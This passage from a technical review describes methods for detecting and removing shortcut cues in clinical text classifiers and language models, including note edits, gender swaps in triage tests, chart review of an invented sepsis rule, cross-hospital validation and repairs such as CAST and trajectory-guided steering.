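Most clinical interventions have used open models, partly for legal reasons. Researchers who obtain MIMIC notes sign an agreement that restricts sharing them, and sending a note to a company's servers can violate that agreement. The drug-use study ran its models on a secure university server. The published version of UNMASK sends texts to GPT-4o, but Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search for cues with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that a hospital could run itself. That model found nine of the ten patterns GPT-4o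 had found. They did not repeat the editing step with gpt-oss-120b.

Researchers who test hosted models therefore often use exam questions or short case descriptions. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built descriptions of emergency visits from the structured fields of a MIMIC dataset and added invented first names. Five models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels. Young and Matthews then swapped the gender and name in 9,346 cases, leaving out 22 with sex-linked conditions. GPT-4.1-Nano changed the urgency level in 9.9% of pairs, Gemini-3-Flash in 11.7% and Nemotron-3-Super in 43.8%.

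Random variation cannot explain these rates for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed only 0.4% of its answers when given the same case twice. But repeating a case does not show how often harmless rewording changes the model's answers, and the gender effect in *Compared to What?* disappeared when it was compared with the effect of such rewording. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of a gender effect. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different levels, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, whereas sensitivity to wording alone should lower each rating about equally often.

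Young and Matthews also tested two models by changing the patient's gender without changing the name. DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated women as less urgent. Gemini-3-Flash did so only when the name changed too, so it would be misleading to say that it "reacts to gender". A prompt that helps with one task may not help with another. Step-by-step reasoning had helped in the drug-use study, but here it increased the share of changed answers in four of the five models and reduced agreement with the hospital's own urgency levels in all five.

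A more direct way to test whether a model relies on stated diagnoses is to insert a wrong one. *ASCENT* (2026) altered the most recent diagnostic impression in 75 cases, for example by replacing it with an unrelated diagnosis, and tested whether o3-mini and a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model still reached a correct diagnosis. This design suits sepsis well because a model that relies on the evidence should not adopt a diagnosis that the evidence contradicts.

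None of the models in these studies is among the strongest of late 2026. The newest models may well be less sensitive to such edits, but each one needs to be tested, because models with similar accuracy can differ in sensitivity as much as the three in van Aken and colleagues' study.

### Cases written by language models

Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested how well six models can do this. For each of 150 MedQA questions, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a particular wrong option correct, then answer the new question. An edit was valid if it was plausible and small and the answer changed as intended.

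Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) were valid. In one valid attempt, the question asked for the dose of a blood thinner for a patient weighing 50 kg. Changing the weight to 100 kg doubled the correct dose, which made the intended option correct. In one failed attempt, the model changed the sex of a patient with signs of Crohn's disease from male to female, which had no bearing on the diagnosis.

| Reason for failure | Attempts |
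|---|---|
| The change did not alter the answer | 385 |
| The change was larger than necessary | 175 |
| The model restated the target answer instead of changing the facts | 104 |
| A program could not read the output | 8 |

MedGemma 27B did best, with 63% valid edits. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced only 10% valid edits, although it answered 82% of the original questions correctly.

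The low overall rate has other possible causes. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some of these options may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Each model also answered its own edited question, so a good edit could fail because the model repeated its old answer. Language models, mostly GPT-4o mini, judged plausibility, and no clinician checked their judgments.

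This task is also the opposite of a shortcut test, where the edit has to preserve the correct answer. Preserving the answer is probably easier, and UNMASK's 94% came from edits that had already passed its automatic checks. The comparison still suggests that researchers should check model-written edits before using them. For a clinical test, a doctor could review a random sample of perhaps 100 pairs without knowing which version is the original.

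### Edits that change too much or too little

*Beyond Accuracy* also tested the effect of race and sex by putting a standard phrase in front of each question, which sometimes produced unnatural text. One case introduces a 45-year-old white man and continues "presents with a 25-year-old woman comes to the physician". The model changed its answer, but the new text contradicts itself about the patient's age and sex. The study reports that such prefixes changed 20% of answers, and it describes the method as a stress test, not a clean measurement of the effect of race or sex.

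Even careful word swaps can change medical facts. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, instructs a language model to exchange all male and female terms, including "mother" and "father", and keep the other medical content exactly as written. If the patient's mother had breast cancer, the swap gives the disease to the father. Breast cancer is rare in men and suggests an inherited risk more strongly than it does in women.

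Other edits change too little. A surgeon's note may contain "home tomorrow", "rehab bed confirmed" and "discharge medications reviewed". If the auditor deletes only the first phrase, the model can still use the other two, and the auditor may see a small drop and wrongly conclude that the model ignores discharge plans. UNMASK avoids this by removing all confirmed patterns from a text together, but the resulting drop can't be attributed to any single pattern. In the toxic comments, removing exclamations such as interjections seemed to affect BERT when other patterns were removed too, but had no clear effect alone.

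The auditor can delete each phrase separately to see which ones matter when the others remain, and delete all of them to see how much the model depends on the plan as a whole. If deleting all of them has a much larger effect than deleting any one, the phrases are substitutes for one another.

### Changing the illness and leaving the cue

A model that always predicts "no sepsis" would pass every test described so far, because its prediction never changes. The auditor therefore also needs edits that change the illness and leave the cue in place.

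*MamaBench* (2026) uses this reverse test for diagnoses in mothers and children. It pairs each case with a minimally edited version that should lead to a different diagnosis. The edit may add a symptom or another illness, increase the severity, change a risk factor or shift the timing. Clinical reviewers checked that each edit changed the diagnosis. If a model gets the first case right but gives the same diagnosis for the second, the benchmark counts the error as diagnostic fixation.

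For the sepsis classifier, the auditor could change a note from "?sepsis, cultures negative, blood pressure 125/80" to "?sepsis, cultures grew E. coli, blood pressure 80/45". A doctor would be much more worried by the second version, although the mention of sepsis is the same. A classifier that tracks the illness should give the second version a considerably higher score, while one that relies on the word "sepsis" will score both nearly the same.

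## Comparing the rule with patient charts and other hospitals

Editing a note can show that a classifier depends on a phrase, but not how many patients with that phrase are ill. To find out, someone has to read the patients' charts.

### Reading the charts of disputed cases

In this invented example, an auditor has extracted the rule "if the note contains *SIRS criteria met*, predict sepsis" from a classifier trained on billing codes. Over 1,000 stays, the rule and the code compare as follows:

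| | Sepsis code | No sepsis code |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in note | 90 | 10 |
| Phrase not in note | 20 | 880 |

The rule fits the labels well, with a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. It also sounds medical, since SIRS often accompanies sepsis.

The auditor pulls the 30 charts on which the rule and the code disagree. Two clinicians separately read each full record, including results that arrived after the prediction, and decide whether the patient had sepsis under the definition the auditor wrote at the start. They don't see the prediction, the rule or the code. A third clinician settles any disagreement.

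Of the 10 patients with the phrase but no code, 1 had sepsis. Of the 20 with the code but no phrase, 17 had sepsis. The code was right for 26 of these 30 patients, so the rule appears to approximate a good label but to be slightly less accurate.

Reviewing only the disputed stays would miss errors that the rule and the label share, so the auditor adds random samples of the undisputed stays. The auditor then shuffles all the charts together so that the clinicians can't tell which are in dispute.

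| Phrase | Code | Stays | Charts read | Sepsis found | Estimated sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90 | 30 | 12 | 36 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| No | No | 880 | 60 | 3 | 44 |

The rule flags 37 of the roughly 98 patients who had sepsis, along with 63 who did not. Its F1 is 0.86 measured against the code but 0.37 against actual sepsis.

The same counts show that the rule tracks how coders bill for sepsis. Among patients who had the phrase but not sepsis, 54 of 63 (86%) have the billing code. Among those who had sepsis but not the phrase, only 17 of 61 (28%) do. Coders evidently bill for sepsis when they see the phrase, which a template inserts for anyone with a fever and a fast pulse.

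These estimates are rough because the samples are small. The 44 patients in the last row are estimated from three charts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 122, so the rule's recall could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. Its precision is also uncertain, but even the top of the range, about 54%, is far below the rule's 90% agreement with the code. The clinicians also read the same phrase as the coders, so they should list the findings behind each verdict.

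### Asking clinicians about the rules

Reviewing rules is much faster than reviewing charts. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues derived 126 rules for predicting death in hospital from 24,508 intensive care cases in MIMIC-II. The rules used measurements, not text. For each rule, fifteen clinicians estimated whether the patients it described had a higher or lower risk than average, without seeing how many had died. Each clinician took an average of 41 minutes to assess all 126 rules. The researchers then ranked the rules by estimated risk and by actual death rate, and investigated those whose two ranks differed most.

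The clinicians expected patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, to die more often than they did. This difference revealed a recording problem. Staff cannot fully test patients who have a breathing tube, and the dataset gave these patients the lowest score, as if they were in a deep coma. About 19% of them died, compared with 28% of patients without a tube who scored below 8.

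Another concerned the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen supplied. A high ratio is healthy, but some rules associated it with more deaths than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled in the average, 332.6. The rules' cutoffs were just above that average, so the rules excluded patients with a filled-in value, nearly all of whom had no breathing tube. Being above the cutoff was therefore a sign that a patient had a breathing tube. Above a cutoff of 336.67, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one.

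The clinicians also made mistakes. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 when a patient's other measurements were fairly good, and underestimated the danger of high bilirubin and high blood urea nitrogen, although earlier studies had linked both to death. A strange rule can therefore accurately describe medicine, or the data, as the asthma rule did. It can also accurately describe a bad model. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of a model that relies on patient information in the background of a medical image.

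Disagreement with clinicians is still informative. When Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules that clinicians disagreed with most, the model did worse on test data from the same source but better on patients from the following four years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made the model worse again.

Their question was a good one because clinicians had to estimate a risk, and the data could contradict their estimates. Asking clinicians whether a rule "makes sense" encourages them to approve anything that sounds medical. The rules were also part of the model, so nobody had to check whether the model followed them. When a rule is extracted from a neural network, clinicians cannot tell from reading it whether the network follows it.

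Studies of explanations from language models sometimes overlook this limit. In *Trajectory-aware risk stratification of oral lichen planus*, two reviewers checked 50 explanations from a model that assessed a mouth disease over several visits. All 50 mentioned changes over time, which the paper presents as evidence that the model used this information. Rerunning the model without the earlier visits would be a better test.

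### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Reviewers often disagree, so *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends using several experts. It also recommends separate ratings for qualities such as relevance and coherence, since a combined score has little meaning. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

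Kappa can be misleading when reviewers approve of almost every rule. Suppose two doctors each call 38 of 40 rules sensible but object to different ones. They agree on 36 rules, or 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89 for the same ratings. An auditor should publish the full table of ratings, because neither kappa nor AC1 shows that the doctors rejected different rules.

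Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to grade how ill patients are before surgery, and two anesthesiologists rated 40 of its explanations blind. The notes given to the model described missing laboratory values as "normal", so an explanation that cites normal kidney function could satisfy a reader even if nobody had tested the patient's kidneys.

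Reviewers can miss some cues. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes and trained models to tell Black patients from White ones. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 at a New York hospital. It relied partly on illnesses more common in one group, but also on words such as "reddened" and "bruising", which nurses wrote more often about White patients. A doctor could easily approve a rule about bruising without realising that it partly sorts patients by race.

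The researchers also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.05). That 54% can't be fairly compared with the model's 0.83, because the model would also have scored about 50% on these ten notes. It had classified four of them correctly and four incorrectly, and was undecided on the other two. The survey shows that physicians could not see the cue in these notes, but it doesn't show that the model was better at detecting it.

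### What a drop at another hospital means

A rule that reflects local habits should fail where the habits differ, so an obvious test is to try it at another hospital. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier that finds self-harm in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The classifier was trained on notes from a large Melbourne hospital, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.85 there to 0.78 at a regional hospital in the same state. A difference in prevalence does not explain the fall, because this measure tends to rise with the share of positive cases, which was slightly higher at the regional hospital (1.7% against 1.4%).

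The two hospitals worded their notes differently. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of their average notes was 0.82 for single words but 0.47 for three-word phrases. The phrase "recent relationship breakdown" helped to identify self-harm only in Melbourne, while "under section 351", which refers to a police power to detain someone, helped only at the regional hospital. Only the Melbourne hospital had an emergency mental health team.

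Any of these differences could lower the score, but only some involve a shortcut. A model that has never seen a local abbreviation for an overdose will miss cases because its vocabulary is too small. Relationship problems may be real evidence of risk that staff at the regional hospital seldom asked about. The people who labelled the notes may also have applied the criteria differently. The study compares the language of the two hospitals but does not trace the classifier's errors to particular words, so it does not establish why the score was lower.

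A different mix of patients can lower a model's score even if the model works equally well on each kind of patient. Suppose a model is right about 90% of simple cases and 70% of complicated ones. Its accuracy is 86% at a hospital where 80% of cases are simple, but 78% at one where 40% are simple. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) addresses this by selecting patients at the new hospital who resemble those in the development data. When four of its hospitals were used as test sites, ordinary validation showed a gap that readers might take as a sign of a bad model, while the results for the matched patients were more nuanced.

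DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, went further in ruling out other causes. Their chest X-ray models lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals, possibly because those hospitals labelled patients by laboratory test, so some positive X-rays might have shown no disease. They counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Simpler models had the same drop. Swapping the left-right markers on the images changed the predictions more than swapping random patches did, which is direct evidence that the models used the markers.

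### Why a steady score is not enough

DeGrave and colleagues also found that their models relied on patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Some of the accuracy the models kept at the new hospitals may therefore have come from shortcuts too.

Hospitals can also share text cues, for example by buying the same record software. If a second hospital in the invented sepsis example has the same template and its coders follow the same billing advice, the rule "SIRS criteria met" will again have an F1 of about 0.86 against the code. The auditor needs to review charts there as well, because that F1 only measures how well the rule matches the second hospital's codes.

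Deliberately changing the link between hospital and label is more informative. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, did this with social history sections from Boston and the University of Washington. They trained classifiers to detect drug abuse, using a mixture in which 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the Boston notes were positive. They then built test sets in which more and more of the positive notes came from Boston, or from Washington, while the overall share of positive notes stayed the same.

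A plain logistic regression on single words had an area under the precision-recall curve between 0.87 and 0.95, depending on the mixture. Ding and colleagues compared it with a version that receives the hospital as a separate input during training and averages its predictions over both hospitals when used. That version scored between 0.90 and 0.94. The plain classifier was better by 0.01 to 0.02 when even more of the positive notes came from Washington, and worse by 0.02 to 0.04 when many came from Boston. One would expect this pattern from a classifier that partly recognises the hospital. Unfamiliar wording cannot explain it, since the training set included notes from both hospitals.

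### Writing style, copied text and later years

If one doctor sees most of the heart failure patients, a model can also learn to use that doctor's writing style as a cue for heart failure. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) trained PubMedBERT on MIMIC-III notes and tested it on notes from other institutions. They also trained it with extra examples, which were estimates of how a discharge summary would have looked if another caregiver had written it. To make these estimates, they matched patients who had similar medications and laboratory results and the same first caregiver, but whose discharge summaries were written by different caregivers.

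The published figures are for the task of finding leftover personal details in de-identified notes:

| Training data | F1 on MIMIC-III | Precision elsewhere | Recall elsewhere | F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 53.3 | 90.1 | 66.9 |
| With generic extra notes | 80.4 | 52.9 | 89.6 | 66.5 |
| With other caregivers' styles | 79.7 | 59.8 | 90.2 | 71.9 |

Varying the style recovered 5.0 of the 12.4 points lost at the other institution, while generic extra notes recovered none, so style probably accounts for some of the drop. The rest could have a different cause, because only precision fell, and recall was higher at the new institution than on MIMIC-III (90.1 against 78.1). This pattern would appear if annotators there marked fewer details as personal. Varying the style helped more with recognising medical conditions, adding more than 7 points of precision and 8 of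 recall.

An auditor without notes in another style could have a language model rewrite the existing ones. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) does this for training data and gives the model a list of clinical terms to keep exactly. The list helps, but a rewrite could keep "pneumonia" and drop "ruled out". In an example from Feder and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote an invented note in a plainer style and omitted the patient's high blood pressure, shortness of breath and X-ray findings. If a prediction changed after such a rewrite, the missing facts could be the reason.

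Copying text between notes is also a problem because it can keep "?sepsis" in the record for days after doctors have ruled it out, and a model may treat each copy as new evidence. *Identification of Semantically Similar Sentences in Clinical Notes* cites a study of 23,630 notes in which staff had typed only 18% of the text in a typical note, copied 46% and imported 36%. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* cites figures of 78% redundant text in shift-handover notes and 54% in progress notes.

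*“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* tested how redundant text affects models on four prediction tasks. Removing it usually did little harm and sometimes improved the results significantly. Adding duplicate notes could turn correct predictions into wrong ones, even though a duplicate adds no information about the patient. Duplicating notes is therefore an easy test to run. If the model has a length limit, the auditor should check that the extra copies have not pushed other text out of the input.

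Testing on later years is also complicated, because writing habits change even when the patients do not. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* estimates that notes at one academic centre grew 2.4% longer each year from 2009 to 2018, and that the share of redundant text rose by 0.7 percentage points a year. At those rates, notes in 2018 were about 24% longer than in 2009, and the redundant share was about 6 percentage points higher.

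A model can also affect later labels. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) tests a billing-code system against codes that staff entered after the hospital had integrated the system into their work. The best model had an F1 of 0.754, or 0.764 with a sampling method that accounts for redundancy. If staff saw the system's suggestions, some of the measured agreement may have come from staff accepting them.

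### Shortcut testing

Tests at other hospitals leave the model as it is and change the data. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* does the reverse. It trains many versions of a model that encode a patient trait more or less strongly, and checks whether their errors change accordingly. For age, the procedure is:

1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the patient's age alongside the disease.
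2. During training, strengthen or reverse the signal from the age output, so that the network keeps more or less information about age. The researchers used 25 settings with five random seeds each, which gave 125 models.
3. Freeze each network and train a new predictor to read age from its internal representation. A smaller average error means that the network encodes age more strongly.
4. Measure how much the model's true-positive and false-positive rates vary with age.
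5. Calculate the rank correlation between the results of steps 3 and 4 across the models. If the models that encode age more strongly also have more uneven errors, the method counts this as shortcut learning.

The main demonstration involved detecting effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. The correlation was −0.22 on the original data, negative because a larger error in step 3 means that the network encodes age less. When the researchers selected training images so that patients with effusion were 11 years older on average, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was 0.12 and no longer significant. The method therefore detected the age shortcut when the researchers had strengthened it and found none when they had removed its source.

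The method's results are less convincing when the correlation is weak. In a skin model, patients with acne were almost 19 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its errors varied with age. The correlation was −0.18 with a p-value of 0.07, so the paper reports no clear shortcut. But a similar correlation, −0.22, counted as a shortcut for effusion. The p-value also depends on how many models the researchers train. The paper states that the method detects shortcuts but does not measure their strength.

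All of these demonstrations use images. To apply the method to notes, an auditor would need the trait for every patient, enough cases in each group to measure errors reliably, and a model that can be retrained dozens of times. Retraining that often is feasible for a BERT-sized encoder but not for a hosted model.

The harder requirement is to control how strongly the network encodes the trait. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained LSTMs on tweets and used a reversed signal to remove information about the author's race. The built-in race predictor fell to 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a new predictor of the same design reached 56.0% on the same representations and 59.7% on new tweets. Step 3 of shortcut testing also trains a new predictor, but it is linear and could miss information that a small neural network would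 find. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports better removal than earlier methods on eight datasets, so newer techniques may widen the range of encoding strengths.

Clinical notes could be at least as difficult as tweets, since Adam and colleagues' model could still identify race with an AUROC of 0.73 after they deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race. If every version of a network encodes a trait about equally strongly, the correlation in step 5 is unreliable. Editing the notes takes much less work than shortcut testing when the test concerns a single phrase. Shortcut testing is more useful for traits such as race, which leave traces in too many words to edit out.

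## Removing a shortcut and checking what replaces it

An auditor who has confirmed that a classifier relies on a shortcut has five main options.

| Repair | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the cue from the notes and retrain | A cue that a program can find | The cue is fixed wording with no medical content, such as a heading |
| Rebalance the training cases | Enough cases where cue and label disagree | The wording has to stay because it is sometimes informative |
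| Suppress the cue inside the model | The model's weights and a way to locate the cue in them | The cue takes too many forms to list |
| Correct predictions at run time | The model's internal scores and some labelled cases | Nobody can retrain the model, and the answers are fixed, such as yes or no |
| Abandon the task as posed | A different task worth doing | Little accuracy is left without the cue |

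The labels need attention first. In the invented sepsis example, coders billed for sepsis when they saw "SIRS criteria met". If the auditor deletes that phrase and retrains the model on the same codes, the model is still trained to predict what the coders did, and the fever and fast pulse that trigger the template will help it do so. Only better labels, for instance from chart review, would change what the model is trained to predict.

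Deletion is the simplest repair, and removing boilerplate may reduce performance only slightly. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool that strips templated and copied text from notes. Language models extracted information from the stripped liver and obstetric notes about as well as from the originals. That study did not look for shortcuts, but it suggests that the deleted text held few facts the models needed. Deleting words that carry meaning reduces performance more, as the lower recall after masking discharge terms showed.

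Rebalancing changes which notes the model trains on without editing them. The auditor sorts the notes by cue and label and takes equal numbers from each group, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with the patterns their system had confirmed. In the 58,028 discharge notes that Sushil and colleagues used, the smallest group for the word "sepsis" is the roughly 1,740 notes that are labeled septic but don't contain the word. Four groups of that size make about 6,960 notes, so the auditor would discard 88% of the data. Half of the remaining notes would be labeled septic, compared with 10% originally, so the model's probabilities would also need recalibrating.

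That sacrifice makes sense only when the cue is strong. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) benchmarked such repairs by varying how often the cue and label occurred together in training, then testing on data with the link reversed. On images of digits, the repairs brought no substantial gains until the cue and label coincided in more than 85% of cases. Results on chest X-rays were more variable.

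### CAST

In August 2026, Mu and Chen published a method for suppressing artefacts inside a clinical text model. They call it CAST, for Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning, and tested it on ClinicalBERT and on Clinical-Longformer, an encoder that reads up to 4,096 tokens. It has five steps:

1. Split the model's activity into features. Each layer of an encoder represents each token as a list of numbers, the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the hidden state by adding up a few features from a large set, here 64 out of 8,192. Mu and Chen trained theirs on 200,000 MIMIC notes.
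2. Label the features. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model, reads the ten passages in which a feature is most active, describes the feature, assigns a category and decides whether it relates to death within 30 days. This happens three times. A feature counts as an artefact only if all three runs put it down to formatting or de-identification and call it unrelated to death.
3. Subtract the artefact features from the hidden states.
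4. Fine-tune the later layers on the corrected states. The earlier layers stay fixed.
5. Score how much each remaining feature contributes to a prediction, so that a person can review it.

The subtraction in step 3 is

h′(t) = h(t) − Σ z(t, j) × d(j), summed over the artefact features j

where h(t) is the hidden state of token t, z(t, j) is how active feature j is at that token, and d(j) is the feature's direction, the list of numbers it adds to the state. In an invented case with two numbers per state, h is (3, 2) and one artefact feature has activity 2 and direction (1, 0.5). The method subtracts (2, 1), which leaves (1, 1). It could have replaced the state with the sum of the clinical features, but the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect and some clinical information would be lost. The drawback is that any trace of an artefact the autoencoder missed also stays in.

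The score in step 5 is

A(j) = Σ z(t, j) × [g(t) · d(j)], summed over the tokens t

where g(t) is the gradient, which shows how fast the model's score for death rises with each number in the corrected state. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. If g is (0.1, 0.4) and a clinical feature has activity 2 and direction (0, 0.5), it contributes 2 × (0 + 0.2) = 0.4. A positive total pushes the prediction towards death.

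This is the same kind of gradient score that did badly on BERT in the planted-shortcut tests, so it needed checking. Mu and Chen removed about 180 features one at a time from each of 30 notes and compared the real change in the score with A(j). The rank correlation averaged 0.976, but the average relative error in size was 38%, so A(j) is better for ranking features than for measuring their effects.

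### Results on 49,832 discharge notes

The task was to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the identified artefacts from the text before training. The table shows the version of CAST with the standard autoencoder, inserted at layer 8 or 11. The F1 scores use whichever threshold worked best on validation notes.

| Encoder and layer | AUROC: ordinary / text deleted / CAST | F1: ordinary / text deleted / CAST |
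|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 / 0.855 / 0.858 | 0.294 / 0.300 / 0.300 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 / 0.823 / 0.843 | 0.261 / 0.290 / 0.270 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 / 0.857 / 0.874 | 0.329 / 0.324 / 0.341 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 / 0.837 / 0.852 | 0.279 / 0.284 / 0.309 |

CAST has a higher AUROC than text deletion in every row, but the difference is negligible in the first row, and deletion has the higher F1 in the second. Each figure comes from one training run, and the paper has no significance test for this comparison. A hospital that wants to remove a few known headings could reasonably start with deletion.

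Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning, using two types of autoencoder in each of the four settings. AUROC improved significantly in four of the eight comparisons. Neither F1 at the tuned threshold nor the area under the precision-recall curve improved significantly in any of them.

Calibration improved most consistently, but it was very poor to begin with. Training gave deaths about 27 times the weight of survivals, which inflates the predicted risks. About 3.6% of the test patients died, so a forecast of 3.6% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.035. The best CAST model did worse, at 0.051, and the ordinary models scored between 0.08 and 0.19. Standard recalibration might have helped more than removing artefacts.

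### Labels without a clinician

No clinician checked the labels. The three runs agreed well (Fleiss' kappa was at least 0.71), but they used the same model and prompt, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. The model also applied "related to death" broadly, to between 71% and 80% of the features.

Some of the published examples look wrong. One feature that pushes predictions towards death is labelled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but the passage printed for it, "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage", looks like standard advice on when a patient should call the hospital. Another feature that raises the predicted risk responds to a soft abdomen with normal findings. A third, labelled as the presence or absence of major surgery, responds to the template heading "major surgical or invasive procedure :", which also appeared in the extracted sepsis rules. All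 three features survived the filter, so the final model could still use them.

The features that most lower the predicted risk respond to "activity status : ambulatory - independent". This is also a template line, but it records that the patient can walk unaided, which is good evidence about survival. Whether to keep it depends on whether staff fill it in carefully, which a language model can't determine from ten passages.

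The study also did not test the models on notes from another hospital. Mu and Chen applied the trained models to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, which come from the same Boston hospital in earlier years, and they acknowledge that this is not a test of distribution shift. AUROC was higher with CAST than with ordinary fine-tuning in most settings, but all three versions of CAST did slightly worse with Longformer at layer 8. A more direct test would be to change the headings in the test notes and measure whether CAST's predictions change less than the ordinary model's.

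### Trajectory-guided steering

Retraining is not always possible. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) instead correct a model's answers as it produces them. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to say whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, entering every summary once with the patient described as male and once as female. Changing the stated gender changed the answer for 9.7% of summaries when the question was about gout and for 53.5% when it was about hypertension.

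These rates probably overstate how much the model relies on gender in normal use. Only the sentence about gender in the prompt changed, so a summary about a "62-year-old man" could be paired with a statement that the patient is female. The study also lacks a comparison with a harmless rewording. Still, a patient whose summary documents hypertension has it regardless of the gender stated in the prompt.

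The method reads the model's preference layer by layer. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and applies the model's own output step to it, as if that layer were the last. This gives a score for "Yes" and a score for "No", and the difference between them is the margin. The method compares an early margin, from just before the layer where the model starts to commit to an answer, with the margin at the final layer:

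- If the two margins have opposite signs, leave the answer alone.
- If they have the same sign and the final margin is larger by more than 0.5, push the answer further in the direction of the early margin.
- If they have the same sign but the margin has not grown that much, push against an early "Yes" and leave an early "No" alone.

At the strength used for the main results, a push adds the early margin to the model's margin or subtracts it. With invented numbers:

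| Early margin | Final margin | Action | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | +3.0 | Push towards Yes | +4.0 |
| +1.5 | +1.2 | Push against Yes | −0.3, so the answer becomes No |
| −1.5 | −1.2 | Leave alone | −1.2 |
| +1.0 | −0.8 | Leave alone | −0.8 |

The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The model had far more correct answers than errors, so the counts differ less than the rates. The published figures imply about 390 corrected answers and 190 new errors among some 17,000 answers, which raises accuracy from about 87% to 88%.

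It is unclear how the first kind of push fixes errors. The final margin already decides between "Yes" and "No", so enlarging it should leave that choice unchanged. Sakib and colleagues report that in most of these errors, the model's layers favored the right answer but the model gave a different one. The prompt also allowed "Questionable", so some fixes may have changed that answer to "Yes" or "No". They also ran a version that allowed only "Yes" or "No", but they don't report its accuracy, which could have settled this.

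### The inconsistency that remains

| Disease | Answers that change with gender, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Diabetes | 35.1% | 21.5% |
| Heart failure | 37.9% | 28.0% |
| Venous insufficiency | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| High triglycerides | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| All 16 diseases | 25.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the inconsistency remains. For hypertension, the answer depends on the stated gender in more than a third of summaries, and the inconsistency got worse for the last two diseases. For those two and three others, the method also lost more correct answers than it gained. A hospital would have to check each disease separately before using the method.

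The corrections seem to concentrate on errors linked to gender. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that occurred under only one gender and 4.9% of those that occurred under both. The first kind could have been easier to change, so Sakib and colleagues tested this by pushing every error towards the right answer by the same amount. This fixed the two kinds about equally often (13.7% and 14.8%).

Together with the overall rate of 17.7%, these figures imply that about 86% of errors occurred under one gender but not the other. This pattern would be likely if the model failed mostly when the prompt contradicted the summary. Reporting errors separately for the true and the false gender would show whether that happened.

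The method's main attraction is that it needs no list of cues, but it needs labelled cases to set its strength. On the drug-use notes, the strength that worked best for the 16 diseases made more correct answers wrong than it corrected, while twice that strength corrected 78.9% of errors and made 2.7% of correct answers wrong. The method also leaves the shortcut in the model, and the auditor can't tell from a correction which cue was responsible.

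### Two measures of step-by-step prompting

Sakib and colleagues also asked the model to reason step by step, which corrected 35.7% of its errors but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had found that such prompting clearly lowered false positives.

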